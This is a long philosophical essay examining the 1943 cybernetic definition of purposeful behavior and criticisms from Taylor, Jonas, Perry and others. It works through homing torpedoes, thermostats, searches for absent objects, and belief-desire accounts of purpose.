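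Another of his examples shows that feedback can be hard to recognize from the outside. Walking uses up a crayfish's oxygen, but the legs also move the gills, so walking replenishes the oxygen too. Walking therefore causes both the shortage and its correction, whereas in a feedback system the shortage would bring about the correction. Someone who measured only the animal's activity and blood oxygen might easily infer a regulating mechanism that isn't there.

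### Serving a purpose and having one

Smith's word "serves" points to a distinction that Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, drew in "A Critique of Cybernetics" (1953). Jonas accused the cyberneticians of confusing serving a purpose with having one. A hammer serves the carpenter's purpose but has none of its own. Rosenblueth and colleagues would have agreed about the hammer, since they said much the same about a gun. Jonas argued that adding a steering mechanism doesn't give a tool a purpose. A homing torpedo takes over part of the work that a gunner used to do, but it still serves the gunner's purpose.

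Jonas argued that the torpedo has no stake in the outcome. A machine still exists when it is switched off, but an animal has to keep taking in food and renewing its body or it will die, and this gives it a concern with its own survival. The mouse matters to the cat because the cat is hungry. Jonas thought the cyberneticians had modeled the cat's senses and movements but left out the desire that connects them.

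Philosophers often put the distinction in terms of intrinsic and extrinsic purpose. As Nahas explains, a knife has an extrinsic purpose, given by its maker or user, while an organism seems to be directed toward its own growth, survival and reproduction through its own activity. He traces the contrast to Aristotle and to Kant, who described an organism as a thing whose parts are both means and ends for one another.

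The 1943 paper called the torpedo "intrinsically purposeful" because of how it performs. In the sense that Nahas describes, which depends on whose end the steering promotes, the torpedo's purpose is extrinsic. Jonas could therefore have accepted everything the cyberneticians said about how it works. Nahas argues that the cybernetic account fails here because it takes the artifact as its model for the organism, when goals must belong to an agent and the functions of artifacts depend on the goals of agents.

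A cybernetician can begin an answer with Perry's earlier point that the thermostat's human origin is "accidental" to the mechanism, which might have arisen in the course of nature. If a landslide assembled a working torpedo, it would steer like one built in a factory. How a thing came to exist is a separate question from how it works now, and having a maker does not prove that it has no purposes.

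A thing can serve someone else's purpose and still have one of its own. A sheepdog serves the farmer's purpose, and it owes its urge to herd to generations of breeders, yet it plainly wants to get round the sheep. In the example of the car, the driver may be a hired killer, who has a purpose while serving an employer's. The navy's purpose in firing the torpedo therefore doesn't show that the torpedo has none of its own.

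This refutes the quick argument from design, but not Jonas's main point. The torpedo from the landslide has no extrinsic purpose, because it has no designer whose purpose it could serve, but that does not give it an intrinsic one. It is just as natural to say that this torpedo has no purpose at all.

The cybernetician would do better to ask why having a purpose should require a stake in survival. A honeybee usually dies when it stings a person, and people knowingly die for causes. Jonas could respond that only a being with something to lose could come to have such purposes. That may be true, but it is a further claim about how purposes arise and needs its own defense.

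Even if a thing must have something at stake to have a purpose, some machine might meet that condition. Jonas's description of a thing that exists equally well when switched off would not fit a machine that had to find its own fuel and rebuild its own worn parts to keep from falling apart. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a paper on the theory of agency, observes that conventional machines still depend mostly on people for their goals and for the repair of their basic structure. It presents this as a limit on what people have been able to design so far, and does not conclude that only living matter could do otherwise. If that is right, Jonas was right to distinguish a cat from a torpedo, but his distinction does not separate organisms from every possible machine.

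Even with that concession, negative feedback would not be a sufficient condition for purpose. A thermostat regulates a room's temperature but does nothing to keep itself in existence. *A Matter of Time* treats feedback as less fundamental than organizational closure, an arrangement in which the parts of a system help maintain the organization that makes their own activity possible. A torpedo could steer far more accurately than any in 1943 and still lack organizational closure.

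## Can behavior be purposeful when its goal does not exist or sends no signal?

People look for things that aren't there, which is an obvious problem for the idea that negative feedback is necessary for purpose, even if it isn't sufficient. On this idea, nothing can pursue a goal without getting some information from it, as a homing torpedo picks up the noise of a ship's propellers. Rosenblueth and colleagues had already given another reason to doubt this by describing purposeful behavior that has no feedback.

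### The snake and the light-blind machine

In 1943 Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that all purposeful behavior "may be considered to require negative feed-back." They reasoned that a thing cannot attain a goal unless signals from the goal direct its behavior at some time. In the same paragraph, they gave two examples of purposeful behavior without feedback: a snake striking and a machine set to run into a lamp it can't sense.

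Nahas thinks the paper uses "feedback" in two senses. In the loose sense, behavior involves feedback if a signal from the goal starts it. In the strict sense, signals from the goal must keep correcting the behavior. All purposeful behavior would then need feedback in the loose sense, but only teleological behavior would need it in the strict sense.

Suppose the frog is at position *g* and the snake's head is at position *x*. With strict feedback, the movement at any time *t* depends on the gap at that time, *g*(*t*) − *x*(*t*). In the snake's strike, the whole movement depends on the gap at the start, *g*(0) − *x*(0). If the frog jumps five centimeters to the side just after the strike begins, a well-aimed snake misses by five centimeters.

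Nahas's reading works for the snake, which sees the frog before it strikes, but it uses the word "feedback" so loosely that nothing has to feed back. Feedback over a longer period doesn't come from this frog. A snake that misses may aim better next time, and natural selection has favored snakes with good aim, but those corrections came from other prey. A newborn snake can strike at the first animal it meets, before it has any misses to learn from. If signals that reached its ancestors count as signals from this frog, the requirement excludes almost nothing.

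The light-blind machine is harder to defend as an example of purposeful behavior because it gets no signal from the lamp. The person who sets it up sees the lamp and points the machine toward it. We could count that person's eyes as part of the system, but then the machine is like the gun, which the authors did not count as purposeful because people can also fire it at random. People could set this machine at random too, so the authors would have done better to leave it out.

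The cyberneticians' argument that purposeful behavior requires signals from the goal also has a gap. It is about what a thing needs in order to attain a goal, but behavior can be purposeful even when it fails, as with their own example of the cerebellar patient who spills the water. Even if attaining a goal always required signals from it, that would not show that trying to attain it requires them too.

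### Looking for a pin that is not there

Perry had described a case of this kind in 1918, in a passage that Nahas quotes. Perry wrote that someone hunting for a pin is not, strictly speaking, responding to any object in the surroundings. The person is not looking for any particular pin, and can keep looking even if there is no pin to find.

Taylor raised the problem against the cyberneticians in 1950. The philosopher Israel Scheffler took it up again in 1959 as the difficulty of the missing goal-object, which he distinguished from a difficulty about multiple goals. The argument runs roughly like this:

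1. People sometimes look for things that are absent or have never existed.
2. When they do, their behavior is purposeful.
3. A thing that isn't there cannot send signals, and nothing can be correlated with it.
4. Therefore, purpose cannot consist in receiving signals from a goal-object or in being correlated with one.

People have often searched for things that did not exist. In the second half of the nineteenth century, astronomers searched for Vulcan, a planet they thought was disturbing Mercury's orbit. They looked for it near the sun during eclipses, and a few reported seeing it. There is no such planet, and Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained Mercury's orbit without one.

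A cybernetician might reply that the astronomers did receive a signal, from Mercury. But they weren't looking for Mercury. Something in the surroundings sets off most searches, but it usually isn't the thing the person wants to find. A loose button, for example, might send someone to look for a pin.

It would be hard to deny that these searches are purposeful. Suppose two people look for a pin in two similar rooms, only one of which contains a pin. Until one of them finds it, both may make exactly the same movements. If only one of them has a purpose, neither can know which. Rosenblueth and Wiener would find it especially hard to treat the two searches differently, because they had used the example of the car to argue that the same behavior deserves the same analysis whoever or whatever is steering.

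The argument that nothing can be correlated with an absent thing is stronger for Vulcan, which doesn't exist, than for a pin in another building. Taylor used "correlation" in the everyday sense of any mutual relation, and being a mile away from a pin in a shop is such a relation.

As Perry remarked, the hunter isn't looking for any particular pin. The world contains many pins, each at some distance from the hunter, and any of them would do. So the search can't get its goal from a relation to some existing pin, even if there is a box of pins in the next drawer.

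The point also shows up in ordinary grammar. If a woman is sitting on a pin, the pin must exist, but she can be looking for a pin even if there isn't one. The nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano thought that this kind of direction toward an object that need not exist was characteristic of mental phenomena. Anyone who believes in purposeful machines has to show either that machines can also be directed in this way or that purpose doesn't require it.

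A goal can also be missing when no one has made a mistake. A carpenter building a table is working toward something that doesn't exist until the work is nearly over. People who build a flood wall are trying to prevent a flood, and if they succeed, there will never be a flood for their behavior to be correlated with.

The examples differ in what information the goal-object provides:

| Case | Signal from the goal-object before the movement | Signal during the movement |
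|---|---|---|
| Torpedo homing on a ship | Yes | Yes |
| Snake striking at a frog | Yes | None in time to matter |
| Light-blind machine set to hit a lamp | Only to the person who sets it | None |
| Person hunting for a pin that isn't there | None | None |

The person in the last row has the clearest purpose of the four.

### Objects, situations and states of affairs

The argument refutes the claim that purpose requires signals from a goal-object, but it is weaker against the 1943 definition of purposeful behavior as directed to a final condition. The correlation in that final condition need not exist during the behavior, and usually it doesn't. A torpedo heading for a ship, for example, has not yet reached it. A definition can mention a condition that never comes about, just as a contract can specify a penalty that nobody ever pays. To refute the definition, the argument needs the further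 premise that behavior can be directed only to conditions involving things that exist.

Rosenblueth and colleagues invited that addition by using "goal" for both final conditions and objects. A final condition, such as contact between the torpedo and the ship, can't send signals because it hasn't happened yet. When they wrote about signals from the goal, they must have meant an object, like the ship or the moving light that their imagined machine chases. Near the end of the paper, they returned to the original meaning and described error as the difference between a thing's present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose."

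When a room is at 15 degrees and its thermostat is set to 20, there is no 20-degree room from which a signal could come. The thermostat measures the room's current temperature and compares it with the setting. So the thermostat, a standard example of negative feedback, works without any signals from its goal. The phrase "signals from the goal" fits machines that chase a target, but not feedback in general.

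Perry's colleague Holt had based his account of purpose on objects. Nahas describes a simple swimming creature that Holt imagined in 1915, with an eyespot on each side of its body. Each eyespot drives a fin on the opposite side:

- Light on one side makes the opposite fin beat, which turns the creature toward the light.
- If it turns too far, the light reaches the other eyespot, and the other fin turns it back.
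- With the two reflexes working against each other, it swims toward the lamp.

With only one eyespot and one fin, the creature would go round in a circle. Holt thought that combining the reflexes made its behavior refer to something outside the creature. That is plausible while the lamp is on, but when someone switches it off, nothing drives either fin, and the creature does not search for the light as a person might grope for the switch.

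For more complicated behavior, Holt replaced the single object with a larger "situation," which Nahas compares with a passage in Rosenblueth and Wiener's 1950 reply. This is a natural step for anyone who wants goals to be part of the outside world, but it helps only if we say which situation is the goal. The hunter's present situation, with its drawers, cushions and loose button, exists but isn't what the hunter wants. The hunter wants a situation in which he or she is holding a pin, and that situation doesn't exist. If the goal can be a situation that never comes about, the missing pin is no longer a problem, but the goal is then no longer part of the surroundings and can't send signals.

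### What would happen if there were a pin

If a goal is a state of affairs that need not come about, we still have to explain what makes behavior directed to one such state rather than another. Perry answered that finding a pin is the "hypothetical complement" of the searcher's present response. He compared it to a key that doesn't exist but would fit a certain lock if it did. The shape of the lock determines which key would open it, and the search likewise determines what would end it.

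An experimenter could test this by dropping a coin, a button and a pin where the person is searching, then seeing which one the person picks up and whether the search stops. The experimenter needs to observe only inputs and outputs. The test also fits the behavioristic method, which can consider what a thing would do in other circumstances.

Machines can pass this test too. In the Second World War, Allied aircraft dropped a torpedo that traveled in circles until its microphones picked up the sound of a submarine, and then steered toward the sound. If there was no submarine, it kept circling until its battery ran out. While it circled, it had no distance from a target to reduce, but it would have turned toward a submarine if one had come within range. It was looking for a submarine in the same hypothetical sense that Perry's hunter is looking for a pin.

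This is probably the best reply the cyberneticians could make to Taylor on absent goals. They would have to give up the claim that all purposeful behavior needs signals from the goal, but they had no good argument for it. They could still hold that an observer can find purpose in outward behavior, at least in simple cases.

It works less well when the goal is impossible. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes spent years trying to square the circle, which means drawing a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that nobody can do this. Hobbes plainly had a purpose, but his efforts would not have achieved it in any possible circumstances.

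We could still say that if there were such a construction, Hobbes would have found it, but this hypothetical test would give a stone the same purpose under the usual logic. Logicians usually treat a statement of this form as true whenever its "if" clause is impossible, whatever follows it, so it is equally true that a stone would have found the construction. A more selective logic for impossible suppositions would need some reason to favor Hobbes over the stone, and the obvious reason is that he was trying.

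A similar problem comes up when the goal is possible but the means are useless. Suppose villagers dance to bring rain. Dancing doesn't affect the clouds, so the dance would not bring rain in any ordinary circumstances. The fact that it would bring rain if dancing caused rain doesn't show that rain is its purpose, because a sneeze would also bring rain if sneezing caused rain, and nobody sneezes to bring rain.

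An observer can't identify the goal of the dancing just from what starts and stops it. The villagers dance when there is a drought and stop when it rains, which looks like a feedback system that doesn't work. But they also carry more water from the river during a drought and stop when it rains, and they don't do that to make it rain. The difference is that they believe the dance brings rain and don't believe this about carrying water. In the rejoinder, Taylor made belief and desire central to his own account of purpose.

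### A representation of the goal

The other way to deal with missing goals is to put something inside the system that stands for the goal. A person hunting for a pin that isn't in the room has an idea of a pin, and that idea exists. The same explanation covers Vulcan, the squared circle and the rain dance, because people can have ideas of things that don't exist or can't happen, and false beliefs about how to cause things.

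Perry was already close to this view in 1917. *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* starts by provisionally defining an action as purposive when its agreement with the agent's expectation determines it. An expectation can influence what someone does now even if the expected thing never happens. Perry held that an event occurs for the sake of a result only if that result, "as prospective," plays the decisive role in bringing the event about. A prospective result may never actually occur.

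By 1918 Perry was explaining purpose with two "propensities," which Nahas illustrates with the maxim "if at first you don't succeed, try, try again." The higher propensity keeps the trials going and determines what counts as success. The lower one consists of the particular things tried. In the hunt for the pin, opening a drawer and lifting a cushion are different movements, but they belong to the same search because both are attempts to find a pin. This describes searching well, even if there is no pin. But Nahas complains that it was never clear what a propensity is. Perry described it with words like "trying" and "impulse," which need explaining about as much as "purpose" does.

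Rosenblueth and Wiener could not easily make any such move. In their reply to Taylor, they insisted that purpose must be "recognizable from the nature of the act," without study of or speculation about the thing that acts. They allowed that the functional method could discover the internal parts that make purposeful behavior possible. But if having a purpose consists partly in having a representation, those parts also help determine whether the behavior is purposeful.

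The psychologist Edward Tolman, who had taken courses with Holt and Perry, faced the same difficulty in the 1920s. According to Nahas, Tolman first held that purpose was a feature of behavior itself, which an observer could identify without guessing at its causes. His student Zing-Yang Kuo accused him of inferring purposes from behavior while claiming to observe them. Tolman soon conceded that purposes were inferred, but argued in 1928 that they were still objective, because he didn't define them by how they felt to the animal.

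The cyberneticians could have adopted Tolman's compromise. Engineers often work out what is probably inside a sealed box by testing how it responds, and there is nothing unscientific about doing the same with a rat. But the inference is uncertain because, as Rosenblueth and Wiener themselves pointed out in 1945, different physical structures can give the same output for the same input.

Two imaginary machines collect pins from a workshop floor strewn with pins and wooden matches. One has a camera and a stored image of a pin, and picks up whatever matches the image. The other drags a magnet. Both come back with the pins, and both would keep sweeping a floor with no pins. An observer could tell them apart by dropping a steel bolt, which the magnet would also pick up. The builder could remove that difference by adding a sieve that keeps only pins, but the second machine would still have no image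 of a pin.

If purpose requires a representation like the stored image, only the machine with the camera can have a purpose, and watching the two machines work will not reveal this difference. A cybernetician could answer that the magnet and sieve together also represent a pin, since they pick out pins just as reliably. But then "representation" only means what the machine would do if there were pins on the floor, and the theory explains Hobbes and the rain dance no better than it did before.

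## Is the goal a fact about the behavior or the observer's choice?

Rosenblueth and colleagues counted behavior as purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to" a goal. Interpretation requires an observer, so the wording leaves unclear whether a torpedo would have a goal if nobody interpreted its behavior. They admitted that the phrase was vague.

### What "may be interpreted" can mean

The phrase could mean that somebody can interpret the behavior as directed to a goal. In that case nearly everything is purposeful, since people have interpreted even storms as attempts to punish them. Or it could mean that such an interpretation would be correct. This excludes storms, but the obvious explanation of what makes an interpretation correct is that the behavior really is directed to a goal, so the definition is circular unless it includes a different one.

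The matching definition of purposeless behavior adds to the confusion, because it covers behavior that "is not interpreted as directed to a goal." Suppose a cat hunts a mouse in an empty barn. The hunt is purposeful because an observer could interpret it as directed to catching the mouse, but it is also purposeless because nobody is there to interpret it. This is probably careless wording. Still, a consistent definition would have to depend either on the interpretations people actually make or on the ones they would be right to make, and the 1943 paper never specifies which.

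The choice of goal matters for feedback too, because Rosenblueth and colleagues measured error against "the final state interpreted as the purpose." Suppose a torpedo is pointing 10 degrees to the left of a tanker and 20 degrees to the right of a destroyer, then turns straight toward the tanker. The turn reduces its error from 10 degrees to 0 if its goal is the tanker, but increases its error from 20 degrees to 30 if its goal is the destroyer. If observers were free to choose the goal, the same turn would be negative feedback for an observer who chose the tanker and positive feedback for one who chose the destroyer.

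One of the points in dispute in 1950 was the difference between vague and general words. A word is general if it applies to many different things, and vague if it has borderline cases. "Polygon" is general, since it covers both triangles and figures with a thousand sides, but it is precisely defined. "Bald" is vague, because nobody can say exactly how many hairs a bald man may have. A definition of purpose meant to cover torpedoes, cats and people has to be general, which is not a flaw. Even a vague word can still be useful, as "mountain" is to geographers.

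The cyberneticians admitted that their definition was vague, but vagueness is not the main problem with "may be interpreted," and the admission did not answer the charge that the definition made purpose depend on the observer. A vague word has borderline cases. People may disagree about whether a large hill is a mountain, for example, and still agree that Everest is one. If an observer can read a goal into anything, "purposeful" has no borderline cases, because it applies to everything. A word can also depend on the observer without being vague. Whether a town is foreign depends on who is speaking, even if the border is sharp.

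### Too many outcomes to choose from

Taylor relied on "Mechanical and Teleological Causation" (1935), by the British psychologist and philosopher C. A. Mace, for the point that one can plausibly call any actual outcome the goal.

If the observer may choose both the goal and the way of measuring distance from it, anything that moves and eventually stops can be described as making steady progress toward a goal. Suppose a leaf falls from a tree, blows past a doorstep, goes over a hedge and ends up back on the doorstep. Its straight-line distance from the doorstep rises and falls. But if the leaf travels 12 meters in all and has covered *s* meters so far, the remaining path is 12 − *s* meters, which shrinks with every movement. By that measure, the leaf makes steady progress toward the doorstep from the moment it leaves the tree.

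A weakness of the trick is that nobody can calculate 12 − *s* until the leaf has landed. While a homing torpedo is on its way, its steering responds to the angle between its heading and the noise of the ship, whereas nothing about the leaf responds to how far it still has to go. The cyberneticians could therefore exclude the leaf by requiring that the error affect the behavior while it is happening, though the snake's strike shows that they could not require this of all purposeful behavior.

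Machines with feedback also have many outcomes. An oil furnace with a thermostat warms the room, heats the chimney and drains its tank, which will eventually be empty if nobody refills it. An empty tank is more literally a "final condition" than a room at 20 degrees, but nobody thinks running out of oil is the furnace's goal.

Taylor would say that we choose the warm room because that is what people want from a furnace. He referred readers to "Teleology and Causality" (1949), by the American philosopher Y. H. Krikorian, for another discussion of how people bring human purposes into such choices.

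On this question, the cyberneticians have a better answer than Taylor allowed. The furnace burns more oil if someone opens a window, but runs as before if someone siphons a little oil from the tank. So it compensates for changes in the room's temperature but not in the tank's oil level. A visitor who didn't know that people like warm rooms could do the same two experiments and get the same results. Human wishes explain why somebody built the furnace and why we notice the temperature first, but they don't determine which of the two quantities it regulates.

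Rózsahegyi reports that Rosenblueth and Wiener dismissed all appeals to human purposes as irrelevant. She partly agrees. A hunting rifle also carries out a human purpose, so explaining a homing torpedo only by what its makers wanted doesn't show how it differs from a rifle. But she thinks human purposes become relevant again as soon as we ask exactly what the machine's goal is.

Her example is a ship's powered steering gear. One device produces a voltage representing how far the helmsman has turned the wheel, and another produces a voltage representing the rudder's position. A third device subtracts one voltage from the other, and a motor turns the rudder until the difference is zero.

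Rózsahegyi argues that the voltage to be matched, which engineers call a reference signal, counts as an internal goal. It is present in the machine from the start and represents a state the machine has not yet reached. The ship's straight course is not an internal goal, because it is a goal only for the people steering. The gear would work on the same principle if they wanted to go in a circle.

This seems the right way to divide the question. Like the set point of the toilet tank, the signal is a fact about the machine, but what it stands for depends on how people have connected the gear to a ship and what they use the ship for. The machine's own goal is then much more abstract than the cyberneticians' examples suggest. Rózsahegyi reports that the cyberneticians gave the source of the sound as the torpedo's goal, but the rabbit as the goal of an artificial dog that chases a rabbit. If the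 dog works by following warmth, its goal by the first standard should be the source of the warmth, and we say "rabbit" because we know what the dog is for.

### Must the act itself show its purpose?

Rosenblueth and Wiener's main defense against the charge of arbitrariness was their rule that purpose must be recognizable from the nature of the act, not from study of the thing that acts. Under this rule, two observers who watch the same act should be able to agree about its purpose, even if one thinks the thing has a soul and the other thinks it is purely mechanical.

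The rule is a useful precaution, because someone who is allowed to look behind the act for a hidden purpose will usually find one, and nothing that happens can prove them wrong. Nahas points out that the rule also has a practical advantage, since treating a system as a sealed box let the cyberneticians model its behavior even when they knew little about the mechanism inside. This was usually the case with the nervous system.

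But the rule can be a claim about method or a claim about what purpose is. The first claim is that scientists should identify purposes by observing acts. The second is that a purpose is nothing more than the outward features of the act. The first does not imply the second. Jurors in a murder trial often have to work out from what the defendant did whether he meant to kill, but they don't conclude that his intention consisted of those actions. They know that they could be wrong about his intention even if they are right about everything he did.

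The 1943 paper argued mainly for the claim about method. Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that the methods for studying machines and organisms were "at present similar." They thought that whether the methods should always be the same might depend on whether one group has some distinctive characteristic that the other lacks, and they had found no such characteristic so far. They knew of many smaller differences, such as that no machine could yet write a Sanskrit-Mandarin dictionary and no known animal rolls on wheels, but they regarded these as narrow kinds of behavior within broad classes that machines and organisms share.

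This makes the common method a policy that scientists could drop if they found a good reason to. The policy is sensible, and it could succeed even if no machine has ever had a purpose. Scientists use similar equations to describe the spread of measles and rumors without concluding that a rumor is a virus. Likewise, the comparison between the two pursuing cars supports using a common method but doesn't show that machines have purposes.

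Taylor could therefore accept the policy and still reject the claim about purpose. He might add that the policy is not a neutral way to find out whether people and machines differ. If having a purpose involves something that doesn't show in inputs and outputs, a scientist who studies only these will report no difference. Rosenblueth and his colleagues also compared machines and organisms by the functional method, and found deep differences in their materials and in how they use energy. But because they had defined purpose in terms of behavior, none of these counted as a difference in whether machines and organisms have purposes.

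A choice by the observer does not necessarily make purpose unreal. Nahas points out that Rosenblueth and Wiener had argued in 1945 that scientific knowledge "consists of a sequence of abstract models." Someone has to choose which features of a thing to include in a model. By the 1943 paper's own account, each of its divisions "singles out arbitrarily one feature, deemed interesting." A librarian can choose to shelve books by height instead of by author, but that choice does not determine which book is taller. Similarly, a scientist may choose to classify machines by what they keep constant, but the furnace regulates the room's temperature regardless of that choice.

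If this is what the cyberneticians meant, "may be interpreted" was an unfortunate phrase, because the observer chooses a classification but not its results. Nahas notes that Colin Pittendrigh and other biologists later took the weaker view that talk of purpose is only a useful way to describe behavior. On that view, if two goals describe a thing's behavior equally well, there is no further question about which goal it really has, though this is easier to accept for a torpedo than for a person.

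### Two goals for the same behavior

Scheffler's difficulty about multiple goals is that the same behavior can fit several goals equally well, so the behavior alone does not determine which one the thing is pursuing. Unlike the difficulty of the missing goal-object, this one can arise even when all the possible goals exist and are in plain view.

Taylor had already used such a case in his rejoinder. According to Rózsahegyi, he observed that the pursuing car's movements would fit a driver who wanted to run the man down, one who only wanted to scare him, or one whose brakes had failed and who might have no purpose involving the man.

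We could try to identify the driver's goal by watching for longer. A driver who only wants to scare the man will presumably swerve at the last moment, and a driver with no brakes will try to steer away from him. To test the limits of this method, suppose that a small machine rolls toward a lit bulb. The bulb is hot as well as bright, so the machine may be seeking light or warmth. An experimenter could try to separate the two with a cold lamp and a dark, hot stove.

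| Trial | If it seeks light | If it seeks warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Hot, bright bulb | Goes to the bulb | Goes to the bulb |
| Cold lamp on the left, dark stove on the right | Goes left | Goes right |
| Dark stove on the left, cold lamp on the right | Goes right | Goes left |

Repeating the first trial can't distinguish between the two goals, but the second trial can. The third tests whether the machine just goes to one side of the room. If it goes to the cold lamp in both the second and third trials, it isn't seeking warmth.

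The machine might instead be seeking blue light, which the experimenter could test with colored filters. Or it might be built to seek light until the end of the year and warmth after that, which the experimenter could test by waiting until January. There will always be more possible goals than anyone has time to test, but every general claim in science has untested alternatives. Physicists haven't ruled out that gravity will change in January, for example. So these cases don't show that goals are especially arbitrary.

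But there are some goals that no trial could separate. Rosenblueth and Wiener remarked in their reply, according to Rózsahegyi, that a light-guided machine may either seek light or avoid it. Suppose that our machine always goes to the brighter of any two places, and let *L*(*a*) be the brightness at place *a*. We can define the darkness there as *D*(*a*) = −*L*(*a*). For any two places *a* and *b*,

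*L*(*a*) > *L*(*b*) exactly when *D*(*a*) < *D*(*b*).

A machine that seeks light and one that avoids darkness would make the same choice under any arrangement of lamps, because making a place brighter is the same as making it less dark. An observer could not tell them apart by their behavior.

A cybernetician can reply that, for the machine, "seeking light" and "avoiding darkness" describe one goal, much as "Oslo is north of Rome" and "Rome is south of Oslo" describe one fact. This seems right, because if nothing in the machine corresponds to the difference between the descriptions, there is no reason to think it has one goal rather than the other.

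The reply is less convincing when applied to people. A child who leaves a dark bedroom for a lit hallway may like the light or be afraid of the dark. In practice these motives would usually lead to different choices, since a frightened child might stop as soon as the hallway was bright enough. But even if two children would make the same choice between any two places, it would still make sense to ask whether one of them was frightened.

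Rosenblueth and Wiener could answer that a frightened child trembles, or tells someone that she is scared. They could use this evidence because trembling and speech both count as output. But the child's trembling is separate behavior from her walk to the hallway. To infer the purpose of the walk from the trembling, an observer needs some idea of how fear is related to trembling and to walking away. That is a theory about what is going on in the child, and the rule was supposed to make such theories unnecessary.

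Rózsahegyi mentions another of Scheffler's examples, a person who aims to become humbler from day to day. Scheffler used it to illustrate a missing goal-object, but it also illustrates how the same behavior can serve two different goals. Someone who only wants to seem humble will turn down the same honors and praise the same rivals. Observers might catch him boasting when he thinks he is alone, but not if he always suspects that somebody is watching. It is still natural to think that the two people have different purposes, and that each can know which purpose he has.

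### Knowing one's own purposes

As Taylor noted, people do not have to watch themselves to know their purposes. A woman who goes into the kitchen for the scissors doesn't discover what she wants by noticing which drawer she opens. Occasionally people do forget why they went into a room and look around for clues. This feels so odd because it puts them in much the same position as an outside observer.

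Taylor's point is a good objection to the claim that people can recognize purposes only by observing acts. It does not follow that a purpose is hidden inside a person. Most people know without looking whether their legs are crossed, but anybody else in the room can see this too. A cybernetician could say that purposes are similar, in that the agent has a special way of knowing a fact that other people learn by watching.

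The comparison works less well when the behavior has not started. A man lying in bed may know that he means to catch the early train. His legs are already in some position, but he has not yet taken a step toward the station. The cybernetician could say that what he knows is how he would behave when the alarm rang. But the man may know what he intends and still be wrong about how he will behave, for example if he sleeps through the alarm.

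What people say about their purposes is not always right either. Someone may sincerely believe that he is criticizing a colleague's work to help her, while everyone else can see from his behavior that he wants to humiliate her. He waits for an audience, and he loses interest once she has corrected the mistakes. Behavior can sometimes be better evidence than the agent's own word, which supports testing claims about purpose against behavior. But it would be hard to describe the man as mistaken if his purpose were whatever an observer chose to read into what he did.

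The 1943 paper relied on the agent's point of view when it based the concept of purpose on awareness of voluntary activity. Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that the purpose of a voluntary act is "not a matter of arbitrary interpretation." This was the paper's most direct answer to the worry that purposes depend on the observer. The 1950 rule excludes this answer because the agent's awareness is not part of the outward act, and a physiologist who looked for the purpose in the brain would be studying the agent's structure.

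They could try to resolve the conflict by saying that awareness explains only where we got the concept. People first learned about heat by feeling it, and physicists later defined temperature without referring to what anyone feels, so they could measure the temperature of things nobody could touch. Scientists might similarly take the idea of purpose from their own experience and then define it by behavior, so that it also applies to torpedoes.

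That is a respectable way to develop a scientific concept, but temperature was accepted partly because it made sense of the feelings it replaced. Hot things usually do feel hotter than cold ones, and physicists can explain the exceptions. A metal railing feels colder than a wooden bench at the same temperature because metal conducts heat away from the hand faster. A behavioral definition of purpose should likewise agree with what people ordinarily know about their own purposes and, where it disagrees, explain why they are mistaken. Rosenblueth and Wiener's definition counts a weighted roulette wheel as purposeful, but it does not explain how a person lying still in bed can know what he intends to do.

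## What did Taylor say purpose is?

In his 1950 rejoinder, Taylor defined purpose in terms of wants and expectations. For example, a man lying in bed can know that he means to catch the early train because he knows what he wants and how he expects to get it.

### Does a critic need a theory of his own?

Rosenblueth and Wiener thought Taylor's criticisms were weaker because he had not said what he took purpose to be. Taylor admitted that he should have, and that the omission made his paper less interesting, but he didn't see why it weakened his criticisms.

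Taylor was right about some of his counterexamples. Someone who can't define a bird can still point to a bat to show that "an animal that flies" is the wrong definition. Taylor likewise needed no theory of purpose to use the clock that breaks down at midnight as a counterexample, since hardly anyone thinks a clock breaks down on purpose.

Rosenblueth and Wiener were willing to call the weighted roulette wheel purposeful, so Taylor could not refute them just by repeating that it wasn't. He had to say what the wheel lacked, which required at least part of a theory of purpose. He also needed one to support his claim that we read human purposes into torpedoes, because that claim assumes that people have purposes in some sense that torpedoes don't.

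It can also be reasonable to keep a faulty theory until there is a better one. Astronomers kept Newton's theory of gravity even though it couldn't fully explain Mercury's orbit. Rosenblueth and Wiener could have defended their concept of purpose in the same way, as a rough tool but the best available. So they had a good reason to ask Taylor for an alternative, though asking for one doesn't answer a counterexample.

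### Desire, belief and behavior

Taylor's definition has three parts. Behavior is purposeful when:

1. the agent desires some object, event or state of affairs that is still in the future;
2. the agent believes that the behavior will help to bring it about; and
3. the agent behaves in that way.

Suppose a woman has left her glasses on a train but thinks they are somewhere in her house. She wants them back and believes that opening drawers will help, so she opens drawers. The definition doesn't require the glasses to be in the house or to send her any signal. If she then remembers the train, she will stop opening drawers because her belief has changed, even though she wants the glasses as much as before.

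According to Rózsahegyi, Taylor's example was a person who sets out to find the philosopher's stone, the substance that alchemists hoped would turn other metals into gold. The person's desire and belief can explain the search even though the stone doesn't exist. This explanation of how someone can pursue an object that isn't there is much simpler than anything the cyberneticians had.

A thermostat doesn't seem to meet the definition. The setting on its dial might count as a desire for a room at 20 degrees, but the definition also requires a belief that running the furnace will warm the room, and nothing in an ordinary thermostat corresponds to that belief. This is why the thermostat keeps running the furnace even after someone has rerouted the pipes to heat the street.

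An obvious objection is that people do most things without thinking about what they want or how to get it. Taylor replied in a footnote that he was using "belief" in a broad sense. If a man's chair collapses under him, we can say he believed it would hold him, even if he had not thought about the chair. Taylor said much the same about desire, so a person can have a desire without feeling it.

This is a natural way to use the words. Ernst von Glasersfeld gives a similar example in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990). When we open the door to a dark basement, we trust that the stairs are still there, without predicting that our feet will find steps.

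But if the man never thought about the chair, he presumably counts as having believed it would hold him because he sat down without testing it, was surprised when it broke, and would have chosen another seat if he had noticed a cracked leg. Much of this concerns what he did and would have done, which is the kind of evidence Rosenblueth and Wiener wanted to use.

### Where the definition came from

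Taylor acknowledged that a 1926 article by C. J. Ducasse, *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology*, had suggested his analysis. Ducasse, a philosopher who also taught at Brown, was answering the psychologist E. R. Guthrie, who had counted some of the body's self-correcting processes as purposive, such as the one that keeps the proportion of salt in the blood steady.

Ducasse compared this with a water tank that refills through a float valve when someone draws off water. He thought this showed that a process can be automatic without being purposive. He argued that we call the restored water level an "end" and not merely an "effect" because we want it to occur. Taylor's objection to finding goals in torpedoes is much the same, though Ducasse made his argument 17 years before the cybernetic theory appeared.

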